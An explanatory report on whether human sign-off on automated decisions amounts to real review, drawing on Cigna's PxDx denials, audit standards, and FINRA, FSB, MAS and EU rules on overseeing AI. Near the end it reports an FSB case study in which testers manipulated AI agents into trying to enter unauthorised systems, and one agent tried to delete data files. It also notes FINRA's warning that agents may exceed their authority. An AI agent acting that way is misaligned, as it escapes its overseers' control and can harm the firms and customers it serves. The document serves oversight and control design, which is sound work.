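Cigna's stronger argument is that the task is simple. If a policy covers vitamin D tests only for certain diagnoses, and the bill lists a different one, a doctor who opens the file may have little to add. Cigna says that more than 200 diagnosis codes qualify for the test, and that the patient's own doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code. But if the task is that simple, somebody has approved a rule, and the doctor's signature on each denial suggests an individual judgement that nobody made.

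Individual judgement would sometimes have mattered. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter so vague that van Terheyden doubted the doctor who signed it had taken much care. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was the way to find one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and reversed the decision. The second doctor apparently looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer, so the review needed to be better as well as slower.

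In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to about 15,000 appeals. Even if Cigna examined all of those carefully, it would learn nothing about the other 285,000 denials.

The cost of a wrong denial falls on the patient or the clinic. Cigna says clinics in its network should not bill the patient after a PxDx denial, in which case the clinic goes unpaid. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and not to its own profits. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

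### The Cigna case in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. California law allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care for reasons of medical necessity, and under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to make such decisions. In March 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge assumed the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and on that basis found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even be said to oversee the software.

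Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions, because they could approve or deny each claim. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected a reading of the plans that would let software decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". This rejection resembles the distinction between approval and review in the Bock ruling, although Bock concerned a lawyer's signature and the Cigna case concerns a promise in an insurance plan.

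Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money, Courthouse News reports. Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, also lost the right to challenge PxDx itself. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for those three, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. Records of which process handled each claim therefore helped Cigna here, but they could also help patients whose claims did go through PxDx.

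In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to decide whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm or that Cigna broke the law. By August 2026, two patients remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides were still questioning witnesses, the patients were due to ask in October for permission to represent a wider group, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. No court had yet decided what Cigna's doctors did.

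### Why organisations end up with signatures instead of reviews

The lawyers and doctors who signed in these cases were working roughly as their employers had arranged, which is a reason not to blame only them. The Pressler lawyer, for example, did not have a copy of Bock's contract, and better training would not have changed that.

The most obvious reason to skip review is its cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim. Cigna had therefore paid many small bills without review, consistent with the break-even rule for reviews. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than an ordinary denial would have cost, so the denials made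 financial sense only if nobody reviewed them properly.

Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the change would create "a negative customer experience" and might raise patients' costs, but went ahead with it. When a review is not worth its cost, an insurer can save that cost either by paying every doubtful claim and bearing the errors itself, or by denying every doubtful claim and leaving the errors to patients and clinics.

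Speed targets also discourage review. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opened a file and found a reason to pay the claim would have looked slower on that scorecard, and nothing in ProPublica's description of it suggests any credit for the correction. Cigna says that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, which may be true of their pay. Hanna's alleged expectation that lawyers spend less than a minute on each lawsuit would likewise have discouraged them from reading contracts.

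It is also easier to tell who caused a delay than who caused an error. A supplier soon complains about a held invoice, but the company may not notice a wrong payment for months. In the debt-collection and insurance cases, most of the people who could have reported errors did not defend the lawsuit or appeal the denial. A reviewer in that position hears about almost every unnecessary hold but almost no mistaken approvals, so approving faster looks like an improvement.

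Some reviewers are allowed to reject an automated output but see too little information to find a reason to. The Pressler lawyer rejected ten complaints in a day, but only for faults visible on the two screens. Two former Cigna doctors said that claims headed for automatic denial lacked basic information about the patient. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that its reviewers are free to reject anything, even if it gives them so little information that they rarely will.

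When the law or a contract requires a signature, the organisation benefits from having one whether or not the signer has read anything, and reading takes time. A court accepts a complaint because a lawyer signed it, and a denial letter looks like a medical decision because it carries a doctor's name. A former official who helped devise PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues had thought it might be in "a legal gray zone" but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

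Someone who signs without reviewing takes on a personal risk. Under New Jersey's court rules, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that they have read it and made a reasonable inquiry, so the Pressler lawyer certified this 663 times in one day. McNulty notes that state ethics committees have called it grossly negligent for a lawyer to send a collection letter without reviewing the file. But the signature did not protect those higher up. Bock sued the firm, the consumer bureau penalised the firm, two partners and a debt buyer, and the California patients are suing Cigna and its subsidiary rather than the doctors who signed.

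## What auditors and US securities regulators accept as evidence of review

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns them that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Cigna's batches of denials, for example, were all signed, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found no problem.

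Every year, American public companies must assess their *internal control over financial reporting*, the procedures that keep their published accounts reliable. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also judge whether those procedures work. In many of these procedures, a manager reviews figures that software has produced. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the binding rules for this audit. The 2013 alert, which calls that standard by its old name, Auditing Standard No. 5, is staff guidance on applying it and adds no rules.

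### Testing the review instead of the signature

AS 2201 ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, reading the documents it leaves behind and repeating it. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that the control works. To repeat the review done by the payments clerk in the earlier example, an auditor might take 25 approved payments, compare each account number with the supplier's record and see whether the clerk should have stopped any. The auditor could also read the clerk's signatures, but a signature looks the same whether or not the clerk compared anything.

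The standard tests a control's design and its operation separately. The design is adequate if a competent person with enough authority, following the procedure exactly, would catch the errors that matter. The control operates properly if such a person actually follows the procedure. Pressler & Pressler's approval step would probably have failed the design test because the screens did not show the contracts, and the operation test because the lawyer barely looked at the screens.

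According to the PCAOB alert, auditors cannot conclude that a control is effective just because they found no mistakes in the accounts. The software may have made none that year. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness in a control similarly depends on what errors could get through, even if none have yet.

The standard is more lenient in other respects. A control can be effective without working every time, and auditors look for *material* misstatements, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors. A company with billions in revenue could send dozens of £4,200 payments to the wrong supplier without approaching that threshold. A clean audit opinion is therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary payments.

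### What a manager's review has to include

The alert pays particular attention to *management review controls*, in which a manager compares recorded amounts with expected ones and investigates large differences.

The comparison has to be detailed enough to expose an error. Comparing revenue by branch or product line is more useful than comparing revenue for the whole company, because a surplus in one place can hide a shortfall in another. The comparison also has to address the right risk. Checking that a company has correctly recorded what its customers owe will not show whether they can pay.

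Managers should set the threshold for questioning a difference well below the size of a material error. If they question only differences close to that size, several smaller errors can pass review and add up to a material one.

The manager also needs reliable data. When a review uses a report from a computer system, the auditor has to test both the review and the controls that keep the report complete and accurate. PCAOB inspectors found audit firms that had not done so, including, for example, firms that never tested the query that extracted the data. Even a careful reviewer can miss an error when the data is bad, as in Citigroup's 2022 London trade, when a missing price made one field show the figure the trader expected.

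Auditors then look at how the manager handled exceptions, the differences large enough to investigate. They need evidence of the steps the manager took, the conclusion and any correction to the accounts. Under the alert, a review that detects errors is more precise than one that merely identifies and explains differences. If a manager explains a $45,000 difference only as "timing", an auditor cannot tell whether anyone looked at an invoice.

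### A monthly review that passes and one that fails

The alert gives the example of a company with four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller, who is in charge of its accounts, compares expenses such as salaries, utilities, facilities and depreciation with the forecast and the previous year's figures. The controller investigates any difference above a set threshold and discusses the results with the chief financial officer (CFO).

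The alert gives no amounts, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an error of $2 million in the year's expenses would be material. In March, the accounting software records a $45,000 repair bill twice at one branch and omits a $40,000 electricity bill at another. The table compares the review described in the alert with a weaker one.

| | Review that passes | Review that fails |
|---|---|---|
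| What the reviewer compares | Four expense accounts at each branch, with the forecast and last year | Total company expenses, with the forecast |
| Difference that prompts a question | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Source of the figures | A system report that the auditor has tested | A spreadsheet that nobody has tested |
| Difference in March | $45,000 too high at one branch, $40,000 too low at another | $5,000 too high |
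| What the reviewer does | Finds both bills, has the accounts corrected and keeps the evidence | Signs |

Both errors are at least four times the threshold in the first review. The low threshold also limits the damage from errors too small to notice. If all four accounts at all four branches were wrong by just under $10,000 in the same direction every month, the total after a year would be just under $1.92 million, still below the material amount. This assumes the forecasts are accurate, because a forecast that is too high can hide a bill the software has recorded twice.

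In the second review, the two errors almost cancel out, so the manager has nothing to investigate and signs in good faith. An error of just under $250,000 could pass every month and add up to nearly $3 million by the end of the year. Telling the manager to be more careful would not help, because the manager correctly followed a bad procedure.

To test the first review, the auditor would take the reports for several months, repeat the comparison and see whether the same differences appear. The auditor would also read notes of the controllers' discussions with the CFO. If the controller never asked about a $30,000 difference that appears in June, the review is well designed but did not operate properly that month.

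With a low threshold, controllers would spend time investigating some correct figures, such as utility bills that rose in a cold month. According to the alert, expenses like these are fairly routine and predictable, but comparisons with a budget may be too imprecise for more complex accounts. For a complicated tax calculation, a company might need both a competent person's review of the whole result and separate controls over its main parts.

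A monthly review usually finds a wrong payment after the money has gone. It can still prevent an error in the accounts, and companies often argue that such a later check makes up for a weak approval step. Under AS 2201, that argument holds only if the later check is precise enough to catch a material error. The second review in the table would not meet this requirement.

Auditors have often accepted too little evidence. The alert reports on the PCAOB's 2010 inspections of 309 audits by eight firms. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on internal control, and inspectors found less serious faults in another 16%. In 39 of the 46, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, since auditors often check the figures less when they rely on a company's controls. Inspectors frequently cited poor testing of management reviews. Compliance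 Week's *All Management Review Controls articles* notes some improvement in the 2018 inspections, but the PCAOB still planned to concentrate on these reviews in 2019.

### What FINRA expects of firms that use AI

Brokerage firms must supervise much more than their accounts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's regulator, requires them under Rule 3110 to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits their business. FINRA intends its rules to be neutral about technology, so a firm must supervise a customer letter drafted by AI just as it would one written by a broker.

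FINRA's *GenAI*, a new chapter in its 2026 oversight report (published in December 2025), suggests that firms monitor generative AI prompts and outputs over time. They might log both, record which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias. The law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes this guidance as much more specific than the previous year's.

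The logs allow someone to repeat a review, which is the strongest test in the PCAOB's ranking. Suppose that an AI system summarises a customer's complaint but leaves out an allegation of unauthorised trading, and a supervisor approves the summary. Someone else can later establish what the system omitted and whether the supervisor could have noticed from the prompt, the output and the original complaint, but not from the approved summary alone.

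Omissions like this deserve particular attention because summarising documents and extracting information from them is the most common use of generative AI among FINRA's member firms. The firm's regular checks should therefore start from the original documents.

The version record matters because an error rate measured on one model may not apply to the next. AS 2201 generally treats automated controls as less risky than those that depend on a person, if the company's general IT controls work. This is sensible for a fixed rule that blocks payments above $50,000, but less convincing for a model that a vendor may replace, unless the company retests it after each change.

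FINRA's advice is much less exact than the PCAOB's on what counts as a good review. It does not specify what share of outputs people should check, how long they should take or how many errors they should catch. The advice is also not binding, as FINRA states in the introduction that the report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. A firm can supervise its AI in other ways, but it still has to comply with Rule 3110. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality testing or both, which is a reasonable prediction of what an examiner will ask about.

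The report also lists risks of AI agents, the first of which is agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval". It warns that agents may exceed their authority or take so many steps that the result is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where a person should be in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that firms were beginning to explore AI agents that carry out trades and others that watch for market manipulation and money laundering, with varying degrees of human oversight. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the post to late January 2026. At some firms, an AI agent may therefore soon handle alerts that compliance staff now investigate.

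### Surveillance reports that staff did not properly investigate

Interactive Brokers, an American online brokerage, had trouble with such alerts long before AI agents existed. Brokers must file a *suspicious activity report* with the government when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or manipulating a market. Interactive Brokers generated surveillance reports that flagged trades and transfers for its analysts to investigate. An analyst who wrongly dismissed an alert let the activity go unreported, just as a clerk who wrongly approves a payment lets the money go out.

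On 10 August 2020, the firm settled with three regulators for a total of more than $38 million:

| Regulator | Amount | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | $15 million | An inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, 2013–2018 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | $11.5 million | Repeated failure to file suspicious activity reports |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | More than $12 million | Poor supervision of accounts and poor detection of suspicious transactions |

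These amounts come from the SEC (2020) and CFTC (2020) announcements and from Mondo Visione's copy of FINRA's announcement, *FINRA Fines Interactive Brokers $15 Million For Widespread AML Failures* (2020).

FINRA's settlement document (2020) describes a compliance staff that was too small for a fast-growing firm and did not reasonably investigate the surveillance reports. The firm's internal auditors reviewed its anti-money-laundering programme but never asked whether the reports used suitable criteria, whether analysts examined them properly and recorded their findings, or whether supervisors checked the analysts' decisions. FINRA found faults in all of these areas. The questions the auditors left out are similar to those in the PCAOB's alert, although the alert concerns company accounts.

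The firm's procedures required the officer in charge to read one of each type of surveillance report every month to check that analysts had handled it correctly, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines, suspends former Interactive Brokers AML Compliance Officer*. That is a small sample. If analysts mishandled 5% of the reports of one type, an officer who picked one at random each month and recognised every mistake would have only a 46% chance of finding a mishandled report in a year. FINRA fined and suspended the officer for failing to set up a reasonable programme.

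Some failures happened after someone had noticed a problem. Financial Advisor reports that the SEC found the firm had failed to file more than 150 suspicious activity reports in one year about trading in the shares of very small companies. The SEC also found that the firm did not file on time even when its own compliance staff had flagged the transactions. More careful analysts would not have solved that part of the problem, because the firm did not act in time on the flags it already had.

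According to CFO Dive, the firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, so no court ruled on them. It agreed with the other two regulators to hire an independent compliance consultant, and FINRA required it to certify that it would carry out the consultant's recommendations.

### Limits that apply before anyone can react

Analysts can investigate a suspicious trade the next day, but a mistaken order can move the market within seconds. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, therefore requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach it. These controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside suitable limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The rule also covers orders that customers send through the broker's connection.

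A person who watches orders go out or approves each one does not replace these controls. If a supervisor mistakenly releases an order a thousand times too large, the broker's software must still reject it. But brokers set their own limits, so an approver can still be useful for orders that are within them but look wrong for a particular customer.

FINRA now also suggests restrictions on AI agents. By the time its 2027 oversight report came out on 7 December 2026, a quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested practices include giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems, keeping detailed logs of what they do and making clear who can shut them down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of the systems that trade, make payments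 or change customers' accounts.

An agent could prepare a £4,200 transfer but leave a person to enter the payment, which gives them a chance to compare the account number with the supplier's record. If they copy the agent's figures without checking them, an incorrect payment will still go out.

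## How bank supervisors and European law treat approval of AI outputs

Under European data protection law, a loan refusal recommended by an AI system can still count as an automated decision if the loan officer who has to confirm it signs without really considering the case. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, go further and consider approval of individual outputs an inadequate way to control generative AI. They want banks to answer for the whole process that produces those outputs.

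These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they deal with different problems. Data protection law gives rights to the individual applicant, while a supervisor worries that a bank making 100,000 such decisions a year may be repeating the same mistake in thousands of them. A European bank may therefore need both a real review of each refusal, to protect the applicant, and good control of the whole process, to satisfy the supervisor.

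The texts also differ in legal force. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are laws, while the Financial Stability Board, Singapore's central bank and the US banking agencies have issued guidance.

| Text | Force | What it says about human review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Restricts important decisions made solely by automated means |
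| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with a later start for credit scoring | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems and override them |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Law | A decision without "meaningful human involvement" is solely automated |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Guidance, in stages from October 2027 | Covers human oversight as part of AI risk management |
| FSB's sound practices | Voluntary | Oversight should match the risk of each use |
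| US model-risk guidance | Guidance | Independent, competent people should challenge models |

### The case for answering for the whole process

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that officials want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process in which they use generative AI, as firms would have done before adopting it. These remarks are not a rule, and the FSB's own guidance still recommends human approval for some actions.

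The argument is strongest for errors that an approver cannot see. Suppose a bank uses generative AI to summarise applicants' bank statements, and one summary omits the income from a second job. The loan officer reads a clear, plausible summary and refuses the loan. Unlike the officer, who sees one summary at a time, someone responsible for the whole process could have tested how often summaries omit income, repeated the test when the vendor changed the model, and looked for a pattern in complaints.

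Testing a process can show how often summaries are wrong, but not which future ones will be. If 2% of summaries omit income in tests, a bank that handles 1,000 applications a day can expect about 20 faulty summaries daily. It still has to find them, improve the software or accept the harm. Responsibility for a process can also become nominal, just as approval can, for example if a senior manager is listed as responsible but never receives the test results.

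### What firms have told the Bank of England

Banks and insurers made similar arguments at three roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025. These were the firms' views, not the Bank's. Participants said that AI agents challenged the idea of having a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

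The same debate has continued in the AI Consortium, a forum of financial firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chair together. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members expected human review to come under strain as firms move AI agents from the back office into markets. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that members observed that firms rely widely on human review but that it may not be practical everywhere. Both sets of minutes state that members' views do not represent the Bank's or the FCA's policy.

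Firms have an interest in this argument because they pay the reviewers, but their practical objection is fair. An approver cannot keep up with an agent that acts several times a second, and an approver who sees only the result may not know what the agent did to produce it.

The proposed alternatives also have gaps. One is wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad events, such as the arrival of unfamiliar kinds of data, to see how its systems respond. This can expose a weakness before launch, but it will not stop a wrong payment during routine operation. Another is a kill switch, which shuts an AI system down. Some consortium members worried that switching off one system could block payments across the financial system.

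Members also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate an AI model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software carries out. For example, an agent could propose any transfer, but the software would send money only to verified accounts. This is a hard block, with the strengths and weaknesses described earlier.

### The FSB's menu of oversight

The most detailed international text on human review is the FSB's June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It proposed 12 practices, on matters from data quality to cyber security, and the tenth is human oversight. The FSB considers oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with oversight that is nominal or driven by "tick-the-box" compliance.

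The draft lists six common forms of oversight:

| Form | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | A health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from software that monitors performance | An alert that accuracy has dropped |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | A chatbot passes on a frustrated customer |
| Human in command | Set limits and decide how much autonomy to allow | An AI agent |
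| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against outputs | A refused loan |

Only human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to approve every output, and the FSB suggests that it may suit cases in which accuracy matters more than speed. Contestability cannot prevent the first error, and it depends on someone appealing. A bank can combine several forms, for example by letting an AI system approve small loans by itself, having a person consider every refusal and hearing appeals.

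To counter automation bias, the draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Such an incentive is unusual and useful. Cigna's monthly scorecard did nearly the opposite by showing how fast doctors had cleared their cases. Quality is harder to measure than speed, because the bank has to find out which approvals were right.

The draft also recommends that firms check whether their reviewers are effective. Firms would record when people override the AI system, look for patterns and use them to improve the system and the review. They would investigate when a reviewer always approves an agent's recommendations unchanged, or overrides them so often that the agent may be at fault. The people who designed a system should not monitor it after launch.

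For agents that handle money, the FSB suggests approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, records of every transaction, and limits on agents' direct access to payment systems. With a £5,000 threshold, an agent could send the £4,200 supplier payment without approval. If the agent had no access to the payment system, a person would have to send payments of any size. FINRA has since made a similar suggestion to American brokers.

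### Approving a rule instead of each result

The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes an FSB case study of a large international bank whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day from card payments, online payments and digital banking. An AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The system helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier.

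The analysts can review a rule, which was not possible with 80 million signals, and they can run it on last month's payments before approving it to see how many frauds it would have caught and how many honest customers it would have stopped. But each approval matters more. If a rule covers a million payments a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, 1,000 customers a day will find that their card does not work. The fall in losses is encouraging, but it does not measure the analysts' catch rate or their false alarms, and other changes at the bank may have contributed to it.

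Unlike the doctors' signatures at Cigna, these approvals match what people actually reviewed.

In its draft, the FSB associates AI agents with the human-in-command form, because an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. But the FSB also wants people to approve high-risk actions and any steps outside the scope that a person first gave the agent. The Asian Banker is therefore only partly right that the draft favours high-level control of agents over approval of individual decisions.

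The draft allows other AI systems to do much of the monitoring of the many steps that nobody approves, while people and institutions remain accountable. According to The Asian Banker, some securities regulators are experimenting with the same idea, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge". Fatigue does not affect a monitoring system, but the system may miss the same errors as the one it monitors, especially if both use the same model or the same faulty data. Human checkers can fail in the same way, for example when two clerks check a payment against the same forged letter.

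### What changed in the final version

The FSB published more than 100 replies to the draft, from banks, card companies, trade associations, consultants and individuals. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the benefits and risks. It asked that the guidance remain based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral about technology, and that authorities not turn the guidance's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). A prescriptive rule written for one bank's fraud system could be useless at another, but the vaguer a principle is, the harder it is for a supervisor to tell whether a bank has followed it.

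The consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory pointed out that the draft treats oversight as a firm's monitoring of its own agents and doesn't address a customer's payment rights when an agent acts without authority. An approval step may help a bank establish who made the mistake, but the customer mainly wants to know who will refund the money.

Despite the officials' doubts about approving individual outputs, the FSB made its guidance on AI agents stricter in the final version, published on 15 October 2026. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

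For a payments agent, the triggers might be an amount above £5,000, a bank account that the supplier changed in the past month, or a task outside the agent's instructions. Separate software should check for them, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not notice that it has gone beyond it, and an agent that an attacker has manipulated may not ask for approval. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

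The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warned instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change matters for approval because a manager who has seen a clerk handle 500 invoices well can reasonably trust the clerk with a slightly unusual one, but an agent with the same record may fail on it in a way that no clerk would.

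All 12 practices are voluntary. According to DIGIT, the FSB describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. A bank does not break the law by ignoring them, though its national supervisor may still ask why it did so.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). Breaking an MAS guideline is not itself an offence, but MAS can count this against a firm when it assesses the firm's risks.

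Firms have up to two years to comply. Sections 3 and 4 take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms should meet sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the earlier date applies to board oversight and risk management systems, and the later one to staff capability and controls throughout an AI system's life.

The expectations for human reviewers probably belong to the 2028 group. MAS's November 2025 draft placed human oversight among the life-cycle controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). A bank should confirm this in the final text, because many summaries describe the draft.

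Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* says that oversight should take into account human weaknesses such as automation bias and decision fatigue, and that firms should document reviewers' interventions. Fatigue depends on how a firm organises the work, so a bank could limit how many cases one person reviews without a break. A record of interventions is useful, but it leaves out the errors that reviewers let through.

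CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final MAS guidelines also hold firms accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is therefore still accountable if the system wrongly refuses someone credit.

The guidelines cover AI agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. For now, the framework for AI agents from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives more specific advice on where to put approval steps, though it is not written specifically for banks.

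### American guidance on models

US bank supervisors have mostly approached AI through *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Their best-known text is a 2011 guidance letter, SR 11-7. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables named it as one of the approaches that international firms have to reconcile with British and EU rules.

The central idea of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get the model changed. According to the letter, this depends on their incentives, competence and influence. These are very similar to the FSB's ability, authority and incentive, but a model validator does a different job from a loan officer who challenges a single refusal. The validator tests whether the scoring model works at all and keeps checking its predictions against what borrowers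 later do. SR 11-7 is therefore closer to the view that a bank must answer for the whole process.

This approach is hard to apply to generative AI. Roundtable participants told the Bank of England that the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was untenable as models became more complex. The US agencies revised their guidance in 2026, so a bank should check whether the new text covers generative AI before relying on it for a chatbot or an agent.

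### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

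A company can also stay outside the rule by involving a person before the decision takes effect, so it has an incentive to simply add a signature. Under the EU guidelines quoted earlier, token gestures do not count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay, and sells them to lenders. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

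The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that an automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough that the word can include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

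The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the agency would not have to follow Article 22 or explain the logic behind the score under the related right of access. The lender would have to provide that explanation but might not know how the agency had calculated the score, so the applicant could get no useful answer from either company.

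The judgment did not ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring met the conditions for one of the exceptions. It also did not set a percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score, so lenders have to judge that from how their staff actually work.

Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications from people with poor scores. The first lender's loan officer sees little except the score and confirms 995 refusals. The second lender's officers examine income, existing debts and the reasons for past missed payments, and lend to 150 of the applicants. The first lender would have great difficulty arguing that its officer makes the decisions, while the second has a much better argument, particularly if its files contain the reasons for both the loans and the refusals.

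Accuracy is not a defence for the first lender, though it might be for a payments clerk who approves nearly everything. The test under Article 22 is how much the outcome depends on the score, whether or not the score is accurate. The officer's five exceptions may not help the lender much either, if they all involved obvious mistakes such as a mistyped date of birth.

### Reviewing before or after

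A lender that cannot afford to review every refusal properly may do better to admit that its decisions are automated. It then needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards, but its reviewers can concentrate on the applicants who ask for a review.

If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing 10,000 refusals takes about 3,330 hours. If a person reviews only the refusals that applicants challenge, and 5% of applicants do so, the reviews take about 167 hours. Reviewing only on request depends on applicants knowing that they can ask. It also leaves 9,500 refusals unexamined, so the lender still needs to check a random sample of them for errors that applicants did not challenge.

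Automation bias is as much a danger in a later review, because the reviewer knows that the system has already refused the loan.

Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching people's rights under the GDPR, including those in Article 22.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The duty on high-risk systems therefore does not cover the £4,200 supplier payment or software that flags suspicious transfers.

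Article 14 of the Act mainly requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 separately requires a lender that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

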